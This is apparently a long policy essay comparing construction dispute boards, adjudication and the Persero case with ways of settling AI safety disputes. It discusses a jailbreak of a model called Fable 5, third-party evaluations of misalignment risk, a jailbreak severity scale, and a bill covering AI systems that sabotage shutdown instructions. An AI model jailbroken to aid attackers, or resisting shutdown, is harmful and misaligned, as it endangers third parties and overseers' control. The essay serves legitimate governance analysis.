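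Other companies have promised less, or less clearly. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded to Amodei's September plan by saying his company would do the same, according to a headline that Akinai cites. It is unclear who OpenAI's evaluators would be or what they could publish. On 29 September President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House over the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement between Trump and six companies on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

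That is a much looser promise than Amodei's, since a company could arguably keep it by hiring an auditor for a brief annual visit. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says more generously that the Accord "advocated similar steps" to Anthropic's, but it also proposes making embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support these evaluators (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, EconoTimes, 2026).

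METR's first reports after the announcement show that an adviser without power can still be blunt. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact anything, and Anthropic redacted nothing. By Akinai's account, they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because the safeguards were good. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

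Anthropic was stricter about METR's next publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. It had the right to remove any non-public information, a broader right than under the October terms, perhaps because the work began under an earlier agreement. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them rested on evidence readers could not see.

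The evaluator also has to stay on good terms with the company. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on an earlier pilot with several companies, METR acknowledged that its work depends on strong relationships with them and that this shaped the process. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit", presumably a way to withdraw without publicity. In construction, the prospect of meeting again encourages the parties to behave well in front of the board, but at an AI company much of that pressure falls on the evaluator.

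### What a board would add

An embedded evaluator hears only one side. METR can question Anthropic's staff and read its records, but no regulator, customer or rival expert is present to challenge what the staff say. If METR's team had been in place in June, it could quickly have checked whether weaker Claude models wrote the same exploit code as Fable 5. But it would have had no procedure for asking Amazon's researchers why they were alarmed, or for asking officials what they thought Anthropic had missed.

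The deployer may know things that the developer does not. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that the software around a model can change what it can do, so a weaker model in a better system may outperform a stronger one. EconoTimes reports the remark as a warning to evaluators who test only the model. Her point is also a reason to hear from the company that built the surrounding software before deciding how dangerous the combined system is.

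Evaluators also lack a definite question that somebody needs answered. Amodei's description of the job is broad, and much of METR's work consists of forming a view of a company's overall risk. One exception is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which considered whether the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had crossed the threshold. That is a good scientific answer, but a dispute board would also have to recommend whether to act as though the models had crossed the threshold, because the parties would need to know what to do.

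A board would only be as useful as the questions it received, and these may be hard to write. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. A construction board has an easier task because the contract already states what the contractor must build and who bears which risk. An AI board would need similarly precise commitments. Still, a dispute can make a question clearer. Once Anthropic and the government disagreed about Fable 5, it was fairly obvious that one useful question was whether the jailbreak could help an attacker do anything that other available models could not help with.

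A board might also handle secret evidence better than a published report can. Anthropic removed material from METR's assessment to keep it from competitors, but it could show the same material to a board and a regulator in a closed hearing. The regulator could then judge the board's reasoning against the full evidence, as an employer and a contractor normally can. A closed hearing would give up publicity, which is the main pressure an embedded evaluator can apply. If an AI board met in private and no tribunal would later rule on the same technical question, a company or regulator could easily reject advice it disliked.

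## The case for decisions that bind at once

Adjudication boards issue decisions that the losing party must obey even while it challenges them. Their supporters point out that delay usually benefits one side. An employer that owes $10 million keeps the money for as long as the dispute lasts, so it has a reason to keep arguing even when it expects to lose. A board that can only recommend payment doesn't change this, but an employer that must pay first no longer gains from delay, because it then has to wait to get any money back.

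The Singapore Court of Appeal's *PT Perusahaan Gas Negara (Persero) TBK v CRW Joint Operation* (2015) quotes a lower-court judge's observation that delay can get the employer a better settlement, whether or not its case is any good, because the dispute interrupts the contractor's income. In an example the court took from Professor Nael Bunni, a contractor runs so short of money that it has to give in before the arbitrators rule.

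Lawyers call the arrangement "pay now, argue later". It partly addresses the complaint from Colorado about having to make the same case twice, because a contractor that wins before the board has the money while the case is argued again.

### From referral to arbitration

Under FIDIC's 2017 contracts, a claim goes through several stages before it reaches the board. The claimant must give notice within 28 days of learning about the event behind the claim and send full details within 84 days (FIDIC, 2022). The Engineer then has 42 days to get the parties to agree and another 42 to make a determination. The claim becomes a formal dispute only if a party objects to that determination. A few disagreements skip these stages, including those over whether a party was entitled to terminate the contract.

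Either party can then refer the dispute to the board, which has 84 days to give a decision with reasons. The members must try to agree, but a majority can decide and can ask the dissenting member to write a separate report. According to *The 2017 FIDIC dispute resolution procedure*, a paper from the British construction law firm Fenwick Elliott, the decision binds both parties and the Engineer as soon as the board gives it. If the decision awards money, the losing party owes it on receiving an invoice, and the Engineer does not have to certify the payment first.

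A party that wants to challenge the decision has 28 days to give notice of dissatisfaction. The parties then have 28 days to try to settle, after which either may begin arbitration. The arbitrators can hear new evidence and arguments and revise anything the board decided. If every step takes the full time allowed, arbitration can start 140 days after the referral. If neither party begins arbitration within 182 days of the notice, the notice lapses.

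| Step | 1999 contracts | 2017 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer seeks agreement, then makes a determination | 42 days in all | 42 days, then 42 more |
| Board decides | 84 days | 84 days |
| Dissatisfied party gives notice | 28 days | 28 days |
| Parties try to settle | 56 days | 28 days |
| Deadline for starting arbitration | None | 182 days after the notice |
| Remedy if a party disobeys a decision under challenge | None stated | Straight to arbitration |

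The procedure depends on the difference between a binding decision, which the parties must obey now, and a final one, which they can no longer challenge. Every board decision is binding from the day the board gives it, but it becomes final only if nobody gives notice of dissatisfaction in time, or if the notice later lapses. Giving notice therefore keeps the decision open to challenge but does not suspend the duty to pay.

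The 2017 contracts give the party that wins a board's decision some leverage. If the other party disobeys the decision, "whether binding or final and binding", and the breach is serious enough, the winner may have grounds to terminate the contract. A contractor in that position can also stop work after giving at least 21 days' notice, which may worry an employer with a half-finished tunnel more immediately than an arbitration would.

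### The Persero litigation

The 1999 contracts were less clear about what happened when a party refused to pay, and an Indonesian contractor dealt with that uncertainty for six and a half years.

In February 2006 the state-owned gas company PT Perusahaan Gas Negara (PGN) hired CRW, a group of three Indonesian firms, to build a pipeline that would carry gas from South Sumatra to West Java. They used an amended version of FIDIC's 1999 contract. CRW later asked for extra money under 13 proposals for additional work, and PGN disputed them. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *CRW Joint Operation v PT Perusahaan Gas Negara (Persero) TBK* (2011) describes the board that heard the dispute. It had one member, Iain McIntosh, whom the parties engaged two years after they signed the contract, so it looks more like an ad hoc board than a standing one. (The 2017 contracts give the parties 28 days from the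 contractor's receipt of the letter of acceptance to appoint the board, unless they agree on another period, according to i-law's *FIDIC Red Book*.)

McIntosh worked from the parties' files and sworn statements and held no hearing. In November 2008 he decided that PGN owed CRW $17,298,834.57. PGN accepted his other decisions on the 13 proposals but gave notice of dissatisfaction with this one and refused to pay. It argued that it did not have to pay yet because its notice had stopped the decision from becoming final.

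Clause 20.4 of the contract made a board's decision binding on both parties, who "shall promptly give effect to it" until a settlement or an arbitrator changed it, but the contract's enforcement terms were much weaker. Clause 20.7 let the winner take a refusal to pay straight to arbitration only if the decision had become final, which it could not do if the loser had objected. PGN could therefore block this quick remedy by sending a letter of objection.

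The gap appears to have been an accident. Under FIDIC's 1977 contract, in which the Engineer made the first decision, a contractor could enforce even an unchallenged decision only through the local courts. FIDIC added an arbitration route for unchallenged decisions in 1987 and kept it in the 1999 contract. Christopher Seppälä, who had helped draft the 1987 clause, later explained that nobody had thought it necessary to mention challenged decisions, since the underlying dispute could go to arbitration anyway. The drafters had provided for a losing party that accepted a decision but failed to pay, and overlooked the more likely case of one that challenged the decision and also failed to pay.

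CRW began an arbitration in Singapore in February 2009 and asked only for an order that PGN pay at once. Two of the three arbitrators granted it that November. The third thought McIntosh's decision should be reviewed, because McIntosh had failed to apply Indonesian law and had awarded CRW more than it claimed.

The Singapore High Court set the award aside in 2010 because CRW had not first asked the board to decide whether PGN had to obey the board's earlier decision. In July 2011 the Court of Appeal agreed that the award should be set aside, but for a different reason. It held that the arbitrators had exceeded their powers and treated PGN unfairly by issuing a final award without letting PGN argue that McIntosh was wrong. The court added that PGN had been obliged to pay all along. It suggested that CRW put the entire dispute before one tribunal and ask for an interim award while the tribunal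 considered the rest.

CRW did so in October 2011. All three members of the new tribunal agreed that the decision bound PGN, but they split over whether they could enforce it before hearing the full case. In May 2013 a majority ordered PGN to pay. PGN still refused and went back to court, but the High Court ruled against it in July 2014.

The tribunal then examined whether McIntosh had been right, and in September 2014 it unanimously rejected two of the nine heads of claim he had considered. CRW's representative had also admitted that the board prepared his witness statement. The tribunal did not find that PGN had proved bad faith or collusion, but it observed that drafting a party's evidence "may not have been advisable". PGN's objections were evidently more than a pretext for withholding payment.

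### The court's reasoning and the dissent

On 27 May 2015 the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the order to pay by two votes to one. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, distinguished whether PGN had to pay now from how much it would owe once arbitrators had gone through the accounts, two questions that PGN had treated as one. The contract required PGN to pay now, even if it had a good argument about the final amount.

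The majority also used this distinction to reject PGN's best legal argument. Singapore law treats an arbitration award as final, and PGN said this one was only temporary because the tribunal might later reduce the sum. The majority replied that the award had permanently settled PGN's duty to pay promptly. If the tribunal later found the sum too high, it could order CRW to return the excess, and both awards would stand.

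The majority rejected the High Court's earlier suggestion that the parties go back to the board. Asking the board to confirm its own order would have taken up to 168 more days, counting the periods for a decision, a notice and settlement talks. The majority also went further than the court had in 2011, holding that the winning party could bring an arbitration about non-payment alone.

Senior Judge Chan Sek Keong disagreed in 95 pages. McCrea's *The Court of Appeal in Persero II* summarises his reasons: refusing to obey the board was not a "dispute" the parties had agreed to arbitrate, the contract gave arbitrators no power to order payment before deciding the full case, and the award was in substance provisional and so unenforceable as an award. CRW would have had to seek a quick judgment from an ordinary court instead.

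The majority's reading better explains why anyone would want a binding board. But Chan's textual argument was reasonable, since providing an express remedy for one kind of decision but not for the other suggests that a contract's drafters meant to treat them differently. McCrea, a lawyer at Fenwick Elliott, doubted one step in the majority's reasoning, that PGN's notice had tacitly covered the duty to pay promptly as well as the amount. Hardly anyone except PGN denied that this duty existed, but two tribunals and an appeal court each split two to one over how to enforce it.

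McCrea called the result "bittersweet" for contractors. CRW had gone through two arbitrations and two rounds in both courts to enforce a decision that was supposed to take effect at once, and the underlying dispute was still unresolved. A commentary published by i-law argues that an employer that can keep the money until the final award has no reason to use the settlement period to settle.

In 2013 FIDIC issued guidance stating that it had always intended a refusal to pay to go directly to arbitration, and it wrote this into its 2017 contracts. Clause 21.4 now requires the parties to comply with the board's decisions even if one of them has given notice of dissatisfaction. Under Clause 21.7, if a party disobeys any decision, the other can go straight to arbitration without another referral to the board or a settlement period. The International Chamber of Commerce also tightened its rules.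 Under the version described in ICC (2015), a party that has ignored a decision cannot argue in its defence that the board was wrong.

These changes give the winner a clearer remedy, but they are not evidence that losers now pay more often. Fenwick Elliott also warns that some countries' laws may not let arbitrators enforce a decision that is still open to challenge. Where the law does not allow this, the 2017 procedure could leave a contractor worse off than before, because it has more stages before a final award.

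### Britain's 28-day adjudication

In Britain, a statute imposes the duty to comply, so the duty does not depend on how well the parties drafted their contract. The Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996 gives the parties to most construction contracts a right to take a dispute to an adjudicator, who by default has 28 days to decide it. The losing party must comply and can then go to court or arbitration. Unlike a standing board, the adjudicator is normally one person, appointed after the dispute arises, who has never seen the site. But the decisions bind in the interim, as a board's do, and there are far more of them to study.

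Nazzini and Godhe (2024), in *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, counted 2,264 referrals through ten nominating bodies between May 2023 and April 2024, the highest number on record and 9% more than the year before. Of the 166 people in the field they surveyed, only 16% said that cases typically finished within the default 28 days, while 48% said 29 to 42 days and 32% said more than 42 days, which requires both parties' agreement. Even the slower cases compare well with FIDIC's 84 days.

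Most of the disputes seem to end with the adjudicator's decision. In the same survey, 52% of respondents said that none of the disputes they saw adjudicated that year went on to court or arbitration, and another 18% put the share below 5%. The respondents were mainly surveyors, lawyers and claims consultants, many of whom earn part of their living from adjudication, so they may be biased in its favour. The court figures are less open to that bias. From October 2011 the Technology and Construction Court gave 219 reported judgments on whether to enforce an adjudicator's decision, which is fewer than 20 a year. It enforced 77% of the decisions in full and refused to enforce any part of 20%. In these cases the losing party thought it had grounds to resist, so a higher share of all decisions is probably enforceable.

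The court mainly considers whether the adjudicator had the power to decide the dispute and treated both sides fairly, and does not normally review whether the decision was right. Menon drew much the same distinction in Singapore, except that a British contractor can take the adjudicator's decision directly to a specialist court.

Parties that cannot delay by disputing the merits have learned to dispute the adjudicator's authority. In *Adjudication Update* (King, Cope and Churcher, 2026), a set of legal seminar slides, the adjudicator Jonathan Cope reports on his own 50 appointments. Eleven ended early, mostly because the parties settled. In 21 of the other 39, someone challenged his jurisdiction. Thirteen of these challenges disputed his right to hear the case at all, and he accepted only three of them in full. The slides still cite the 2024 King's College report as the best source of statistics,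 but also report that one nominating body's low-value cases rose 29% in the six months before October 2025.

The system can also leave a contractor with money it was never owed, at least for a while. British law allows this to keep cash moving. According to 63% of Nazzini and Godhe's respondents, the most common type of claim is the "smash and grab", in which a contractor asks for payment, the employer misses the deadline for disputing the amount, and the contractor claims the whole sum because of the missed deadline. The employer may later ask another adjudicator what the work was really worth, but it has to pay first.

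People evidently obey adjudicators without fully trusting them. King and colleagues cite an earlier King's College survey in which 40% of users had at some point suspected an adjudicator of bias. Yet few cases reach a judge, most likely because losing parties expect the court to enforce the decision anyway.

### What would bind an AI company or a regulator

A construction employer nearly always gains from delay, because it keeps the money until someone orders it to pay. In AI, who gains from delay depends on whether the model is running when the dispute begins. A developer accused of leaving a dangerous model online can keep earning while it argues. If a government has already ordered the model offline, the developer loses users every day while the government can take its time. A duty to obey the board first and argue later could help in either case, but it would need a legal basis, most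 obviously a contract, a licence condition or a statute. Applying these to AI boards is an inference from construction.

A contract would be the quickest to arrange. A developer and a cloud company that sells access to its models could agree that a board may order a safeguard switched on within, say, two days, and that arbitrators will enforce the order. Amazon was selling access to Fable 5 in June, and its own researchers had found the jailbreak. With such a clause, it could have asked a board to order a fix. But the order would have bound only Amazon and Anthropic, and the government could still have shut the model down that Friday.

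Orders to do something are also harder to enforce than orders to pay, because a court can seize $17.3 million from a company's accounts but cannot train a new classifier itself. The contractor's right to stop work suggests a better remedy. If a developer ignored the board, the deployer could suspend the model on its own service without waiting for a judge or owing the developer anything for the interruption.

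AI companies have made at least one contract that gave outside experts a decisive role. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their arrangement came to include a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is difficult to write into a commercial deal. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a press report that a 2023 agreement had used profits of about $100 billion as the test for AGI.

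In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft turned instead to an "independent expert panel", which would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI had to keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so a great deal of money depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

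The panel probably no longer exists. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but on 27 April they amended their agreement again. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI (2026), and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032. The April announcement does not mention the panel. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and the panel seems to have nothing left to decide. Neither announcement names a member, and nothing public suggests that the panel ever considered a case.

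Even on paper, the panel was very different from a dispute board. It had one question to answer, and only a declaration by OpenAI could trigger it. The announced terms gave it no role in following the work beforehand, and its answer would have settled commercial rights, not whether any model was safe to use. OpenAI's announcement also did not say whether either company could challenge the panel's finding. Still, for six months, two companies with a long and valuable relationship were willing to let outsiders settle a technical question between them. They then rewrote the deal so that the question no longer mattered, and OpenAI said they did so for simplicity and predictability. The parties to a safety dispute could not remove the question so easily, because changing their contract would not stop a jailbreak from working.

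A licence condition would bind companies that had never agreed to a board. A regulator could permit a developer to offer a frontier model only if it obeyed the board's decisions, and could suspend the permission if it did not. The United States currently has no such licence, since Executive Order 14409 ruled out a compulsory one. The condition would bind only the developer, so the regulator could keep a model suspended even if the board decided it was safe enough to return.

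Only a statute could reliably bind the regulator too. The Fable 5 order already required compliance first. Anthropic shut the models down within hours, but it had no fixed date for a neutral hearing of its objections. A statute could let the government order a model offline at once and give the developer a right to a prompt board decision, which both sides would have to obey until a court ruled. Judges might still be reluctant to enforce that decision against a security agency, given how wary the D.C. Circuit was of interfering in military procurement. Lawmakers would also have to accept that a mistaken order to restore a model may do irreversible harm, whereas a contractor can be made to repay money, as happened after the expansion of the Panama Canal.

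The deadlines used in construction would be too long for these disputes. Fable 5 was available again after 19 days. By then, even a British adjudicator might not have reached a decision, and a FIDIC board would still have had more than two months left. A useful deadline would probably be about a week, which only members who already knew the model could meet.

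## The case against a standing board

People who want much stricter control of AI and people who want very little of it could both object to a standing board. The first group thinks a public authority must make safety decisions to protect people who would have no seat at a board's hearing. The second thinks AI companies and their partners can settle most disagreements themselves, using a shared standard and their own committees. A third objection, which depends on neither view, is that a construction board interprets a contract that divided the risks in advance, and developers, deployers and regulators have no such contract.

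### Why a regulator might refuse

If an employer and a contractor both accept a poor settlement, few other people have reason to complain, but a poor deal over a jailbreak can harm people outside it. Suppose a developer and a regulator agree to leave a model online while the developer works on a fix, and a criminal uses the jailbreak to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital carried much of the risk but had no say in the deal, except through the regulator.

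American law already reflects this concern. The Administrative Dispute Resolution Act allows federal agencies to use mediation, and binding arbitration if all parties consent. But it directs agencies to consider not using these methods when a matter raises significant questions of government policy, seriously affects people who are not parties, needs a full public record, or may have to be reopened as circumstances change. All four conditions arguably applied to the Fable 5 dispute.

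The Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) supports the same conclusion. The Court let the Federal Communications Commission use a private company to help run a subsidy programme, largely because the Commission kept the final say. By that reasoning, a regulator could probably take a board's advice, but a statute that made a private board's decision final over the regulator's objection would be much harder to defend. Congress might avoid the problem by filling the board with public officials, though the board would then look more like a specialist court than a dispute board.

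Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, writes in its framework for frontier AI that the government "must never be replaced as the central regulatory authority" (ARI, 2026). Private verifiers would help check developers' work under government supervision, but only once there was a strong market of them that the industry could not capture. The government would still make the final ruling on whether a developer had met its obligations, and courts would promptly review any emergency order.

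Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that banks have those supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks voluntary monitors would end up more like Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before it collapsed. This is a good argument against a board that a developer could leave whenever it disliked the result. It has less force against a legally required board that included a regulator, because Andersen's audits included no opposing party to challenge what Enron said.

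The Center for American Progress also wants a public authority to decide, but does not trust the president to do so alone. It would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. These protections would apply whichever law officials used. The Center imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing the other. A panel of security engineers would be poorly placed to stop that. Judges and legislators have more relevant powers, including the power to make officials explain themselves.

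### What a developer could do about an order

Two bills in Congress would give officials explicit power to restrict a model and give the developer a way to object. Members introduced both on 23 July with bipartisan support, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

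Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, this means a real risk that the model would help cause a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time.

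The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and rule. The Secretary would have to disclose all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. Anthropic got far less in June, when, by its account, officials offered only spoken evidence. But the Secretary, who issued the order, would also choose any hearing officer and make the final decision on whether it was justified.

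No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, unless the developer claimed the law itself was unconstitutional. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. The federal district court in Washington could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but filing a lawsuit would not suspend the order.

A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, which would protect developers from an indefinite suspension but would not have helped Anthropic much. If the June order had been a provisional order under this bill, and Anthropic had asked for a hearing the same day, the Secretary's ruling would have been due on 12 July, 11 days after Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

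The bill would also stop officials from using other laws, such as export controls, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any such attempt, and the order would be unenforceable. Officials might answer that they acted for another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign nationals, and the parties would then argue about motive, as Anthropic and the Department of Defense did.

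The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, with shorter deadlines. A developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Meanwhile, it would have to comply or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

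This bill mainly concerns systems that escape control. It covers incidents such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or killing at least 10 people through behavior its developer never intended. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so a jailbreak that researchers found in tests, as Amazon's researchers did, probably would not qualify.

Amodei called the legislative proposals in his November essay an "early outline". Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. They don't include an appeals procedure, so lawmakers who started from this list would presumably have to add one.

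Neither bill looks close to becoming law. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of that Congress have shown an appetite for stricter rules, but that any law would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light ones.

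The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already gives the European Commission's AI Office the job of supervising the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model that seems to pose a concrete risk across the Union. The Office can then open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer offers legally binding. The Commission can also require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that still disagrees can go to the EU's courts, though the decision normally stays in force unless the judges suspend it.

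The scientific panel has independent members and continues from one case to the next, as a standing dispute board does during a project. But the Commission chooses the members, the panel's task is to support the authorities, and a developer has no right to refer a disagreement to it. The structured dialogue is closer to dispute avoidance, except that the Office both hosts the dialogue and is a party to it.

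| Proposal or law | Who can restrict a model | First answer to an objection | First ruling by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for American Progress | The executive branch, temporarily | Not specified | A court, perhaps followed by Congress |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | From the Secretary, within 30 days of a request | District court, normally only after a final order |
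| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | From the Secretary, within five days | D.C. Circuit, with no deadline for its ruling |
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | From the AI Office, if it opens a dialogue | EU courts, with no deadline for their ruling |

None of these routes guarantees a neutral ruling within a week or two. Someone who thinks public authority must decide may accept that, because keeping a model offline too long does less damage than bringing a dangerous one back too soon. Even so, the FRONTIER Act would leave room for a board. The Secretary could ask a standing panel to hear the technical evidence and advise on it, but would still make the decision.

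### Leaving it to the companies

The case against a standing board is that problems with deployed models can be fixed without one, so it would mostly add meetings. Developers know their models better than any outsider and can often change a safeguard within days. In June the government ordered Fable 5 offline, but Anthropic built the new classifier, and could presumably have done so without an order and with less disruption. Anthropic and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also sorted out the agency's blocked requests, apparently without anyone having to rule.

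Internal committees can have considerable power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. When the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, the agreed terms gave the committee authority to require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. A dispute review board has no comparable power, and neither does METR at Anthropic.

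But the committee supervises only one company. Nothing in those terms lets a deployer or a regulator bring a dispute to it, and its members answer to the Foundation, not to both sides. It could do little about the government's request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, because the people who wanted the limit were outside OpenAI. A committee like this can make a developer more careful, but it is much less likely to persuade an official who already distrusts the developer.

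In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes an arrangement between an internal committee and a regulator. Ball doubts that an ordinary government agency could adapt fast enough. The government would instead authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to join. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users did with its models. Several bodies could compete, with safeguards against competing on leniency.

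Ball counts settling disputes about how rules apply as part of governing, so one of these bodies could reasonably run a dispute board. But the bargain would disadvantage outsiders such as the hospital in the earlier example, which would find it harder to sue the developer and would have had no part in choosing the body that certified the model.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

If companies are to settle disputes without a referee, they need a common way to say how bad a problem is. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with its Project Glasswing partners. The scale has four criteria:

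- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. A jailbreak scores highest if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
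- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, scores zero.

The four scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may not lower the result, but they may raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because the developer has no quick fix. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

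Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that month would have been serious if somebody had used the model to find the flaw before any other tool could. If somebody jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the attacker gains nothing because every scanner already detects it, so the case scores CJS-0 even though the model has done the same thing.

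Judging a jailbreak by the capability it adds is sensible, and it would stop people from treating every bypass as an emergency. But it also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. Anthropic says weaker models could do everything Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. If so, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak would score CJS-0, however quickly it was found. An official worried that the safeguards had failed within days of launch would learn little from that score.

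Another problem is that the baseline appears to include other companies' models, so it rises whenever anyone releases a more capable one. If two developers released models with the same dangerous skill, each could cite the other's model to call a jailbreak of its own harmless. A regulator might reasonably want to measure a jailbreak against the tools that existed before either release.

Applying the scale also takes judgment. Two competent people could disagree over whether a model's output would speed up an expert or only help a novice. Anthropic has invited researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 for it to review, but under the draft nobody is responsible for settling disagreements over a score. A developer and a government in open conflict would probably need someone to do this, even if partners who trust each other may not. The scale might therefore be more useful to a board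 than as a replacement for one.

### The missing contract

Probably the most serious difficulty with carrying the idea over from construction is that an unelected panel would be making public policy. When a construction board hears a claim over hard rock, it checks what the two sides agreed in their contract and does not have to consider whether the state should be building a tunnel at all. A board deciding whether a jailbreak was bad enough to withdraw a model would have no agreed answer to rely on and would have to choose one itself.

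Construction contracts are less exact than this suggests. FIDIC's contracts let a contractor claim for ground conditions that an experienced contractor could not reasonably have foreseen, and engineers can argue at length about what that means in a particular tunnel. Boards can still apply the test because both sides accepted it when they signed. A text for AI deployment could therefore be fairly loose and still give a board something to interpret, if the parties had agreed to it.

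Developers' published safety frameworks are the most obvious candidates. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, follows the approach described in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), in which companies design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they had. Asking whether a company has kept its written promises is close to what a construction board does.

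The promises may be too general, however. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, distinguish a principle, such as requiring frontier systems to be safe and secure, from a rule, such as requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. Rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly. They recommend starting mostly with principles and moving towards rules over time, because the risks are changing fast and nobody yet understands them well. If they are right, the texts will be vaguest in the early years, when a board would most need precise ones. Ziosi lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still faces.

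The company also writes its framework alone and can change it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could make a significant change as long as it published a justification within 30 days of the change. A tunnel contractor could not change its contract on its own in this way. One remedy would be to have the framework in force on the day a model is released govern any later dispute about that model. The developer could still improve its framework for the next model.

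State laws bind even companies that have not signed an agreement, but they mostly require developers to publish and report information and do not set an acceptable level of risk. They may also not last, because the FRONTIER Act would largely bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers.

Even a reporting duty can be hard to interpret. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the European duty to report serious incidents depends heavily on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason. A board could help with such questions, but so could clearer guidance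 from a regulator, which would apply to every company at once.

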